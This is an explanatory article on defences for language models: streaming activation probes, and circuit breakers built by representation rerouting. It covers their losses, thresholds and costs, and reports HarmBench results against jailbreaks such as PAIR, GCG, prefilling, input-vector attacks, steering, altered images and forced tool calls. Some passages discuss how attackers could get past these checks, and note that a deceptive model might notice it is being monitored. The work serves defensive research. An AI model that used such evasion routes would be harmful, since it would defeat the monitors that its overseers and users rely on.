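Their solution is to weight the tokens by the probe's own scores. They first smooth the scores with a sliding window of 16 tokens, and then compute

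$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\, \ell(\bar{s}_t, y), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar{s}_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours the highest scores. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the highest score matters, and as it grows very large, all positions count equally.

Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 opening positions with smoothed scores of −2 and 10 later positions at +6. These are the scores we want, but with equal weights the loss is 1.91, and almost all of it comes from the opening. With softmax weights, the opening gets only 0.3% of the total weight and the loss drops to 0.009. The probe can therefore give the opening low scores with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score somewhere later.

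In a harmless exchange, the same weights increase the penalty for a false alarm. If 99 positions score −2 and one scores +6, the equally weighted loss is only 0.19, because the error is averaged with 99 correct scores. The softmax loss gives the high score 97% of the weight and comes to 5.81. This suits a monitor that stops the answer at its first alert, since a single false alarm would cut off a harmless response. Weighting by the size of a score regardless of its sign would not work, because a confident −2 on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange would again count against the probe.

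At the start of training, all the scores are close together, so the weights are nearly equal and training still pushes the scores for the opening somewhat in the wrong direction. The weights become selective as the probe learns to separate harmful from harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a loss based on the highest probability reached so far, which matches how a streaming monitor operates. However, only the highest-scoring position then guides each adjustment, which can make training difficult, and the smoothed softmax loss gave better results.

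The deployed probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average because storing one number per conversation is more convenient. The researchers did not test also using the moving average in training.

### Labelling smaller pieces

Softmax weighting lets the probe learn which tokens to flag, but the label doesn't indicate whether those tokens are the harmful ones. A probe could achieve a low loss by giving a high score to a suspicious phrase in the user's question and low scores to the dangerous instructions in the model's answer.

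Iris's developers label smaller pieces, using a language model to divide each conversation into chunks that each contain one request, action or explanation. The model then works through a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using only the conversation up to that point. When the answers are uncertain, it follows more than one branch and labels the chunk only if every branch leads to the same verdict. Unlabelled chunks stay in the conversation as context but do not contribute directly to the loss. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it, so training does not penalise the probe for alerting before the command.

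The loss applies softmax weights within each chunk instead of across the whole exchange. To test the difference, the researchers trained pairs of recurrent probes that were identical except for their labels. One pair had these partial AUROCs:

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
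| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The other two pairs, trained with different learning rates, showed the same pattern. The probe trained on whole conversations was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained harm, but much worse at locating it. It would be good enough for choosing accounts to investigate, but not for interrupting an answer at the right moment. Most of the Iris conversations are many thousands of tokens long, so the gap may be smaller for the single exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues label.

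Even with chunk labels, the timing of alerts is imperfect. At the looser of two thresholds tested, the first alert fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful conversations. It came earlier in 279 and later in 795, and the other 168 had no alert. Some of Iris's apparent false positives were probably errors by the labelling model. Iris flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones, and many of the flagged chunks appeared to be harmful when the researchers read them.

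### Setting the threshold

The loss determines how the probe ranks texts, but the number of alerts depends on the threshold, which developers set on data not used to train the probe. When comparing probes and classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Google's researchers chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, with the most weight on false positives in ordinary traffic.

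Iris uses separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's assistance because harmless text of the two kinds tends to score differently. The researchers first set each threshold on harmless chunks, then moved both by the same amount until at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation conversations contained an alert. They calibrated on whole conversations because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a session.

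A threshold guarantees a false positive rate only on traffic like the data used to set it. When the Iris threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless conversations, it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and nearly 10% of the harmless conversations from one data vendor. An operator whose users work in security would have to recalibrate the threshold and probably accept lower recall.

### The cost of a score

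A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. For a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues use the figures of 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion in total, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. Even a probe that read twice as many numbers would need only about one ten-thousandth as many operations as the classifier.

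Iris is nonlinear and has a memory, but it reads only one layer and needs about 688,000 operations per token. Turning 5,120 numbers into 64 features accounts for 655,000 of them.

The probe's arithmetic is only part of the overhead. The serving software also has to move activations to the probe and hold back each token until its score arrives. The Iris researchers measured the overhead on Beam with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

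### Asking the model, or rewriting its activations

Operators with more computing power can use prompted probing to make the activations easier to read. The monitor adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and runs the model again. A probe then reads the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. Prompted probing uses a template similar to that of Linear Artificial Tomography but trains on labels.

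Tillman and Mossing tested prompted probing on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labelled examples, and its advantage over an ordinary last-token probe was greatest when examples were scarce. It also worked relatively well when trained on English and tested on other languages. Asking the model directly and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" was a strong alternative that needed no training data, and Linear Artificial Tomography did not outperform this method. But with enough examples, all the supervised probes could do better than asking, most clearly at spotting false answers.

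The extra run makes prompted probing unsuitable for checking every token and better suited to rechecking a suspicious passage. When there are several categories to check, putting the question after the passage saves computation, because the model processes the passage once and only the short question changes. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a deceptive model could detect from the question that it is being monitored. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it adds no question to the text.

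Their other approach does the extra work before deployment. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for one recognisable concept. Their autoencoder's list had about 512,000 entries, of which 64 were nonzero for each token. They picked the 1,000 entries that differed most between harmful and harmless examples, took each entry's highest value across the passage, and trained logistic regression on those values.

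This outperformed ordinary probes on most of the tasks, but not on film reviews with few examples, and it transferred poorly from English to other languages. The gain depended on taking the highest value across tokens, which made probes on the original activations worse. Earlier studies had found little benefit from sparse autoencoders, so the case for them is weaker than for prompted probing. Tillman and Mossing did not systematically compare either method with a classifier trained for the task, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence.

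### How many harmful examples are enough?

A developer worried about a rare kind of misconduct may have plenty of harmless conversations but only a few confirmed cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether adding many negative examples helps when a probe is trained on only 1 to 10 positive ones. One task was detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9B, using 1,750 negatives. The other was detecting dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, using 340 negatives.

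Compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, adding extra negatives raised the five best probes' recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 points for dishonesty. AUROC rose by about 0.05 on both tasks, but this gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives. The extra negatives did not clearly help the spam probes on text messages, where AUROC rose slightly but recall fell by about 3 points.

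Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the number of examples this way worked about as well as doubling it with real ones. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated text. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples.

Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so results on spam may not hold for a policy that separates a penetration test from an intrusion. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training data. Iris, by contrast, was still improving at a million labelled chunks. Its recurrent design performed about as well as a version without memory when trained on 10,000 chunks, and did better only with more data.

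## How does a circuit breaker interrupt a harmful answer?

Representation rerouting (RR) builds the interruption into the model's weights, whereas a probe only detects a harmful answer and needs other software to stop it. Zou and colleagues introduced RR in 2024. It uses a short period of extra training to change the model's activations on harmful text while preserving them on other text. When the retrained model starts to write a harmful answer, its later layers receive activations unlike any they learned to process, and the text turns into nonsense.

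### Training a copy against the original

Training uses two copies of the same model and updates only one. The other stays frozen, meaning its weights never change, and provides activations for comparison. At each step, both copies read the same text, and a loss measures how closely their activations agree.

Even in the second copy, most of the weights stay as they were. Beside each weight matrix $W$ in the layers they want to change, the researchers place a low-rank adapter, a pair of much smaller matrices $A$ and $B$:

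$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, the size Chua and colleagues used when they retrained circuit breakers, contains 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Zou and colleagues preferred adapters to changing the weights directly because training was more stable and the model kept more of its abilities.

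The technique comes from their 2023 work on representation engineering, where Zou and colleagues named it Low-Rank Representation Adaptation, or LoRRA. Ordinary fine-tuning compares the model's predicted words with the desired ones, while LoRRA compares activations. In its first form, the researchers computed a contrast vector $v$ for each input, added a multiple of it to the original activation $h$, and trained the adapters until the new activation $h'$ came close to the result:

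$$\lVert h' - (h + \alpha v) \rVert_2$$

After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, so the method adds no overhead at run time. Rerouting also uses adapters and the frozen original model, but it has no target activation. On harmful text, training only requires the new activation to move away from its old direction.

### What the model reads during training

Training should change the model's activations on the harmful text in the circuit-breaker set and leave them the same on the text in the retain set. Zou and colleagues made the circuit-breaker set by prompting an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and answers across many categories. They discarded examples that closely resembled the test cases in HarmBench, the benchmark they later used for attacks. The retain set included ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection and examples from XSTest,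 a dataset for finding models that refuse too much.

The harmful answers used for training can come from a source other than the model being trained. The model's activation at each token depends only on the text so far, so reading an answer produces the same activations as writing it. The researchers can therefore train on harmful answers without first finding a jailbreak that produces them.

When a model trained to refuse, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads a harmful request, its activations may reflect an impending refusal. Training a circuit breaker on those activations could disrupt the refusal instead of the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore added training examples that keep the harmful answer but omit the request. The model then processes the answer as if its refusal had already failed, as happens in a successful jailbreak. Adding these examples lowered the average success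 rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They inserted a small attack network between two layers and trained it to make the model comply with harmful requests, so that the defence could learn from activations that looked less obviously harmful.

The retain set for Llama-3 also contains refusals. The rerouting loss applies to users' text as well as to answers, so training could also disrupt a refusal that follows a request about building a bomb. Without refusals in the retain set, the model might answer a plain harmful request with nonsense instead of refusing politely. Leaving them out reduced the average attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but it also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of 10,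 from 8.0 to 7.7. The researchers made neither adjustment for Mistral-7B because it had no comparable refusal training.

Developers can change what the circuit breaker interrupts by changing its training examples. For agents, Zou and colleagues added harmful tool calls that GPT-3.5-turbo made when carrying out harmful requests. For a model that accepts images, they added harmful questions and answers based on descriptions of photographs.

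### The rerouting loss

On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, with negative values replaced by zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert_2 \, \lVert h' \rVert_2}\right)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. A new activation of (4, 3) gives (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The table shows this and three other possibilities:

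| New activation | Cosine similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Turning the activation by 16 degrees, from (3, 4) to (4, 3), hardly reduces the loss. It reaches zero only at a right angle.

Without the ReLU, the opposite vector (−3, −4) would have a loss of −1, lower than the perpendicular vector's loss of 0. Training would then keep turning activations past the right angle until they pointed in the opposite direction. That would use training effort better directed at preserving the model's behaviour on harmless text, and it might not hide the harmful content, because (−3, −4) carries the same information as (3, 4) with the signs reversed. With the ReLU, an activation can still end up there, but the loss stops falling at the right angle, so this loss doesn't push it any further.

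Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on a vector's length. An activation of (30, 40) still has a loss of 1, so making the same vector longer or shorter doesn't reduce the loss.

### The retain loss and the schedule

On retained text, the loss is the ordinary distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h - h' \rVert_2$$

For an original activation of (3, 4), the retain loss is 0 if the activation stays the same, 1.41 if it becomes (4, 3), and 45 if it becomes (30, 40). Unlike the rerouting loss, the retain loss penalises changes in length, because harmless text should produce nearly the same activations as before.

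The total loss at step $t$ out of $T$ is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

The constant $\alpha$ was 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral, and training lasted 150 steps. For Llama-3 the weights changed as follows:

| Step | Rerouting weight $c_s$ | Retain weight $c_r$ |
|---|---|---|
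| Start | 10 | 0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 |

During training, the rerouting weight falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$ while the retain weight rises from zero to $\alpha/2$. At the start, the two copies of the model are identical, so the rerouting loss is at its maximum and the retain loss has nothing to correct. As the adapters begin to change the activations on harmless text too, the increasing retain weight helps pull those activations back. The whole procedure took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor with a batch size of 16.

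### Why layers 10 and 20?

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of both 32-layer models and put adapters in every layer from 0 to 20. The loss at layer 10 can adjust only the adapters up to that layer, while the loss at layer 20 can adjust all of them. The layers after 20 keep their original weights. They were trained to process activations that point in certain directions, but on harmful text they now receive activations that point in other directions.

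There is no theoretical reason for choosing these two layers in particular. The researchers chose their settings by testing them against a fixed set of attacks from HarmBench's validation data, and they used layer 16 instead for the image model. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed a successor called RepBend and found that it worked best from layer 20 onwards.

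Training settings that work for one model don't necessarily work for another. When Chua and colleagues applied the Llama settings to Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss stopped improving early and attacks remained effective. They raised $\alpha$ from 10 to 32, the number of steps from 150 to 500 and the batch size from 16 to 64, and also tried layers 9 and 24, but the circuit breaker still protected Qwen less well than Llama. They had reimplemented the method themselves as a baseline for a competing one, so a more thorough search might have found better settings. Even so, developers will probably have to search for new settings for each model.

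### What happens when the model runs

Zou and colleagues prefilled answers with the opening of instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug, then compared activations in the original model and the one retrained with circuit breakers. They expected little change at layer 5. At layers 10 and 20, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations usually fell sharply partway through the prefilled words, before the model had generated anything. One Mistral answer consisted of fragments such as "ain ain ain ista ista ista". Meaningless output tends to continue once it starts, because each meaningless token becomes part of the input for the next one.

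The activation vectors often grew much longer as well, although neither loss required this on harmful text. On the bomb prompt, they lengthened clearly at layer 20 but not at layer 10.

A circuit breaker can also take effect after the model has started to answer, as happened with Mistral when the researchers put hyphens between the letters of the drug's name. Cosine similarity fell only slightly, but the vectors in the later layers became much longer. Zou and colleagues say that models under attack often start on harmful content, then lapse into nonsense before revealing anything useful. These few examples illustrate the mechanism but are not enough to establish how often it acts in time.

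Nonsense is unhelpful, especially when the circuit breaker has misfired on a harmless request and the user doesn't know why. It also makes over-refusal harder to measure. The researchers could not rely on phrases such as "I cannot help" to detect refusals, so they also checked perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.

They suggest using a probe to detect when the circuit breaker has acted. The software could then stop the answer and replace it with a message that the request appears harmful. This probe would look for the disruption that rerouting causes, whereas the halting probes in their experiment looked for harmful content in a model without circuit breakers.

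Measuring that disruption by cosine similarity would require running the original model on the same text, which would be expensive. Vector length needs only the retrained model. A simple version could raise an alert when

$$\lVert h_t \rVert_2 > \theta$$

at layer 20, where $\theta$ is a threshold set on harmless conversations. The researchers proposed the idea without testing it. Such a probe would make the refusal clearer, but it would add little protection, because an attack that leaves the activations undisturbed would get past both the circuit breaker and the probe.

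### Where should the activations go?

Rerouting grew out of RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their aim was to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from a model. RMU also has a loss for text to forget and another for text to retain, but it moves every activation on the first kind of text towards the same random vector:

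$$\lVert h' - c\,u \rVert_2$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length one and $c$ is a large constant. If $u$ is (1, 0) and $c$ is 10, the target is (10, 0). The perpendicular activation (4, −3) from the earlier example has a rerouting loss of zero, as does any activation at 90° or more to the original. Its RMU loss is still 6.7, because that loss reaches zero only at the target.

The long target vector helps to disrupt the model because each later layer adds to the activation it receives, and a large random component can outweigh these additions. The right length varies, and Zou and colleagues found that $c$ needed extensive tuning. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant, Adaptive RMU, that sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length. With a multiple of 2, the target for the activation (3, 4), which has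 length 5, would have length 10.

RMU adjusts only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide knowledge more than erase it. Its effects under attack resemble those of a circuit breaker. In a small test with one biology and one security prompt, an automated search made the original Yi-34B model answer within 50 steps. The model trained with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

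Zou and colleagues compared the cosine loss with RMU's loss and with another that used a new random target at each step. They report the average attack success rate over six attacks, followed here by the MT-Bench score:

| Loss on harmful text | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random target (RMU) | Training failed | 2.8% / 7.1 |
| New random target each step | 9.7% / 8.0 | 6.1% / 7.4 |
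| Cosine similarity (RR) | 2.5% / 8.0 | 7.0% / 7.5 |

On Mistral, both random targets gave better protection than rerouting but scored lower on conversation, by 0.4 points for the fixed target and only 0.1 for the changing one. The case for the cosine loss is therefore that it trains reliably and preserves ability, not that it gave the strongest defence on both models.

Its freedom of destination also has a drawback. Simko and colleagues show that the rerouting loss can be rewritten as

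$$\max(0,\, 1 - d), \qquad d = 1 - \text{cosine similarity}$$

so it pushes the old and new harmful activations apart until the distance $d$ reaches 1, and then stops. Nothing in it keeps new harmful activations away from harmless ones. In the two-number example, (3, 4) could move to (4, −3) at no cost even if harmless text already produced (4, −3). Nor does the loss bring harmful activations together at a common destination, such as a refusal.

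RepBend adds a term that makes activations on unsafe prompts resemble one another, with the aim of producing consistent refusals. It also pushes harmful activations away by ordinary distance, which has no upper limit. Simko and colleagues warn that training can run away as a result and needs careful stopping rules. They propose a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\big(d(h', p) - d(h', h) + m\big)$$

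The vector $p$ is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. The loss reaches zero when a new harmful activation is closer to this average than to its original by at least the margin $m$. A corresponding loss keeps harmless activations close to their originals and away from $p$.

### Why might it stop attacks nobody has seen?

Zou and colleagues expect rerouting to work against new attacks as well as known ones. An attacker can word a request in many ways, but every successful attack ends with the model writing a harmful answer. The researchers argue that the representation behind this answer does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so they call the method "attack-agnostic". If they are right, developers need examples of the outputs they want to prevent, but not of all the inputs that might elicit them.

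They add that a model writes its answer one token at a time. A filter that checks the prompt once has only one chance to recognise an attack, but a circuit breaker can interrupt the answer at any token, so the attacker has to keep it from triggering throughout the answer.

The argument depends on the assumption that harmful content produces similar activations regardless of the prompt, language or format that elicits it. Simko and colleagues make the same assumption for their own method. The architecture does not guarantee this, because an activation depends on all the earlier text, including the attack, so the same harmful sentence can produce different activations after different prompts. The assumption matters especially when training examples contain answers without requests, since the training must then carry over to similar answers that follow an attack.

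Chua and colleagues' measurements only partly support the assumption. The harmfulness signal was weaker in answers to requests disguised as code, and in Llama's late layers the activations for these answers pointed away from the refusal direction. The measurements cover only two directions in a model without circuit breakers, so they do not show that rerouting fails on such requests, but they are a reason to test it.

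The training examples must also cover the relevant harms. Zou and colleagues found that protection depended largely on how close the examples were to the harm being tested. They limit their claim to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. Instructions for finding weaknesses in a server aren't that kind of content, because the same answer may help the server's owner or an intruder.

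Even with good coverage, rerouting only moves the activations that the original model used for its harmful answers. Other activations might lead to the same words, and an attacker who can search the model's internal space directly may find them. Simko and colleagues note that circuit breakers are less effective against attacks that optimise the input vectors directly, without finding real words that produce them.

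## What did the original circuit-breaker experiments show?

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested whether rerouting protects a model against attacks not used in its training. Rerouting cut the attacks' average success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, while scores on general ability tests hardly changed. The researchers also tried rerouting on a model that accepts images and on an agent that calls software functions, and compared it with probes that halt a harmful answer. All the models they trained had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they limit their claims to single-turn conversations.

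### How the researchers measured attacks

The harmful requests came from *HarmBench*, a public benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled its 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, in areas such as cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. They removed or rewrote requests that many people might make for good reasons, so HarmBench tests clear cases of harm and reveals little about requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses.

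HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model does what the attacker asked or clearly tries to. Malware that doesn't work still counts, because the benchmark measures willingness rather than skill. A version of Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned for the purpose, classifies most of the answers. HarmBench also fixes their length at 512 tokens, since Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of length alone could change a measured success rate by up to 30%. Zou and colleagues checked the classifier's labels by hand, which was sensible because an answer may start out helpful and then turn into nonsense.

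They tested each model under ten conditions. In one, they made the request without any attack. Five used existing jailbreak methods:

- prompts written by people
- prompts evolved automatically (AutoDAN)
- prompts developed against a different model (TAP-Transfer)
- prompts that a second language model revises after seeing each answer (PAIR)
- character strings found by automated search (GCG)

For a seventh condition, the researchers translated the requests into six languages. In the last three conditions, they used attacks that need unusual access: prefilling the answer, optimising the input vectors directly, and steering the activations towards compliance. Some commercial services allow prefilling, but the other two attacks require a copy of the model.

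The main comparison was with R2D2, the adversarially trained Mistral model from the HarmBench paper. Mazeika and colleagues trained it to refuse while continually improving a pool of 180 attack strings against the model as it changed. This training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, while rerouting took 20 minutes on one.

### Success rates on text

The table gives the attack success rate in each condition as a percentage, followed by two measures of ability, MT-Bench and Open LLM. The Open LLM score is the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

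| | Mistral, original | Mistral, rerouted | Mistral, R2D2 | Llama, original | Llama, rerouted | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Written by people | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Evolved prompts | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transferred prompts | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Revised by a model | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
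| Character strings | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Input vectors | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Steering | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
| Open LLM | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

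R2D2 did better than the rerouted Mistral against character strings, the kind of attack used in R2D2's training, and slightly better against translated requests. The rerouted Mistral did better in the other eight conditions, often by a wide margin, as with prefilling. These results are consistent with the idea that a defence aimed at harmful answers carries over to new attacks better than a defence aimed at one attack.

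The comparison isn't controlled, however. Mazeika and colleagues started from Mistral's base model, while Zou and colleagues started from the chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and used different harmful examples. The starting model or the data may explain some of the difference in results. The paper doesn't test adversarial training on the same chat model with the same examples, which would be a fairer comparison.

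The researchers had also used HarmBench's validation attacks to choose their settings, so the attacks were not entirely new to them. They could have favoured settings that suited those attacks.

Prefilling, input vectors and steering account for two-thirds of Llama's original average attack success rate. Without these three attacks, circuit breakers reduce the average from 17.8% to 2.4%, which is still a large reduction but from a lower starting point. Llama's refusal training already stopped most attacks that an ordinary user could attempt, apart from character strings.

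An average also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose among methods. Someone who tries all ten on the rerouted Mistral will succeed on at least 23.3% of requests, the rate for the most successful single method, in which a second model revises prompts using the defended model's answers. This was also the most successful text-only attack on the rerouted Llama.

Zou and colleagues could have made their strongest attacks stronger. They prefilled answers with a generic opening and acknowledge that a more specific one can work better. In their input-vector attack, they searched for vectors that made an agreeable opening likely, but did not try to keep the activations near their original direction, as an attacker who understood rerouting might.

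Earlier studies had found that models were easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data. In the translation tests, however, the original Mistral complied with 50.7% of requests in Mandarin, Italian and Ukrainian, but with only 6.6% in Zulu and 14.5% in Guarani. The researchers did not explain this. A small model may write too poorly in Zulu to give a recognisably harmful answer, in which case the low rates would be little evidence of safety. Rerouting Mistral worked least well in Thai, where 12.8% of requests still succeeded, compared with 1.7% for R2D2.

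The 2024 paper includes no test of whether rerouting works equally well on larger models. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This suggests the small models in the circuit-breaker experiments were not unusually easy or hard to attack for their time, but it isn't evidence that rerouting works equally well on larger ones.

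### Cygnet

Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. No attacks succeeded in nine of the ten conditions, so its average success rate of 0.8% comes entirely from the input-vector attack. Zou and colleagues describe the improvement over Llama as roughly two orders of magnitude, though the averages in the table differ by a factor of about 48. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama on both measures of ability.

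Cygnet's results are the best in the paper and the hardest to interpret. Cygnet combines several methods, so readers cannot tell from its scores how much the circuit breakers contributed. The gains in ability must have come from something else, since rerouting alone slightly lowered Llama's scores.

There was also a commercial interest. Nine of the paper's ten authors list an affiliation with Gray Swan, a security company that launched publicly in July 2024 with Cygnet as one of its first two products. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2024) called Cygnet an "illustration" and "a relatively small model", and offered it free through a website and for a fee to software developers. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* invites everyone to test the model's safeguards and concedes that no existing model, including Cygnet, can guarantee absolute safety. Gray Swan has since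 begun offering Cygnal, a separate system that classifies and blocks harmful inputs and agent outputs at run time.

### What did the protection cost?

Rerouting reduced general ability only slightly. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.07 points for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama. The Open LLM average stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell by half a point for Llama. Both models lost about two points on one test in that average, HellaSwag, which involves choosing sensible endings to short passages.

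R2D2, the adversarially trained Mistral, looks much worse than Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it was not trained from that chat model, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of adversarial training alone. Its MT-Bench score of 6.00 is 21% below the 7.60 that Zou and colleagues measured for the chat model, although they put the decline at "over 8%" in the text of their paper. Mazeika and colleagues had given the same chat model only 6.5, which would make the gap about 8%. On Open LLM, most of the difference comes from TruthfulQA, where R2D2 scored 45.5 against the chat model's 66.8. R2D2 did better on two of the other five tests.

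Over-refusal was the clearer drawback. The researchers took 500 English requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, after filtering out toxic ones. Refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama (11 to 31 requests) and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral (10 to 17). The paper has no error bars, and seven extra refusals are too few to estimate Mistral's increase with any precision.

On the same test, the refusal rate was 10.6% for R2D2 and 20.6% for Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time. Llama's rate after rerouting was therefore low by the standards of 2024, but it had nearly tripled, which would mean about 40,000 more refusals per million such requests.

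The test also used WildChat requests, which are mostly ordinary. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test. XSTest contains such requests, but it was not an independent test because the retain set included examples from it.

### Images

An attacker can also hide an attack in a picture by adjusting its pixels. Researchers have spent years trying to make image classifiers resist such changes, and have usually had to give up accuracy to do so. A circuit breaker has the narrower task of stopping the harmful text that the picture leads to.

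Zou and colleagues applied rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They selected 133 of the most plainly harmful requests, each paired with an image, from the benchmarks HarmBench and MM-SafetyBench. The attack, projected gradient descent, adjusts an image's pixels within a fixed limit until the model is likely to start its answer by agreeing to the request. They compared the rerouted model with the original and with the original plus a safety prompt, an instruction to refuse harmful questions. People judged the results.

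| | Original | With safety prompt | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with ordinary images | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Success with altered images | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| MMMU (multimodal understanding) | 34.7 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA-Wild (visual conversation) | 79.2 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

The safety prompt helped only when the model was not under attack. Rerouting reduced compliance under attack by 84%, from 121 of the 133 requests to 19. Protection varied with the type of harm: no altered image led the model to produce malware or hate speech, but 22.9% of those in the illegal-activity category succeeded. Some categories contained few examples, so these differences are only a rough guide.

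The result supports acting on the harmful answer instead of on the attack. It doesn't show that the model recognises altered images any more accurately. The researchers say that rerouting would not defend against an attacker who only wanted the model to mislabel an object, because the wrong label would not be harmful in itself.

### Agents

To test agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests, each with a description of a function that the model could call. In one, the user asks the model to email somebody, falsely telling them that they have won a $10 million lottery. The requests covered cybercrime, disinformation, fraud and harassment. GPT-4-turbo judged whether the model had complied, because HarmBench's classifier had not been trained on function calls.

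In a second condition, the researchers forced the model to begin its response with the name of the function. This is a form of prefilling that major providers offered as a feature.

| | Llama-3-8B, original | With safety prompt | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied when asked directly | 58% | 29% | 8% |
| Complied when forced to call | 82% | 78% | 14% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 74.8 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

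The paper reports reductions of 84% for direct requests and 83% for forced calls, although the rates in the table work out at 86% for direct requests. Performance on ordinary function calls did not decline.

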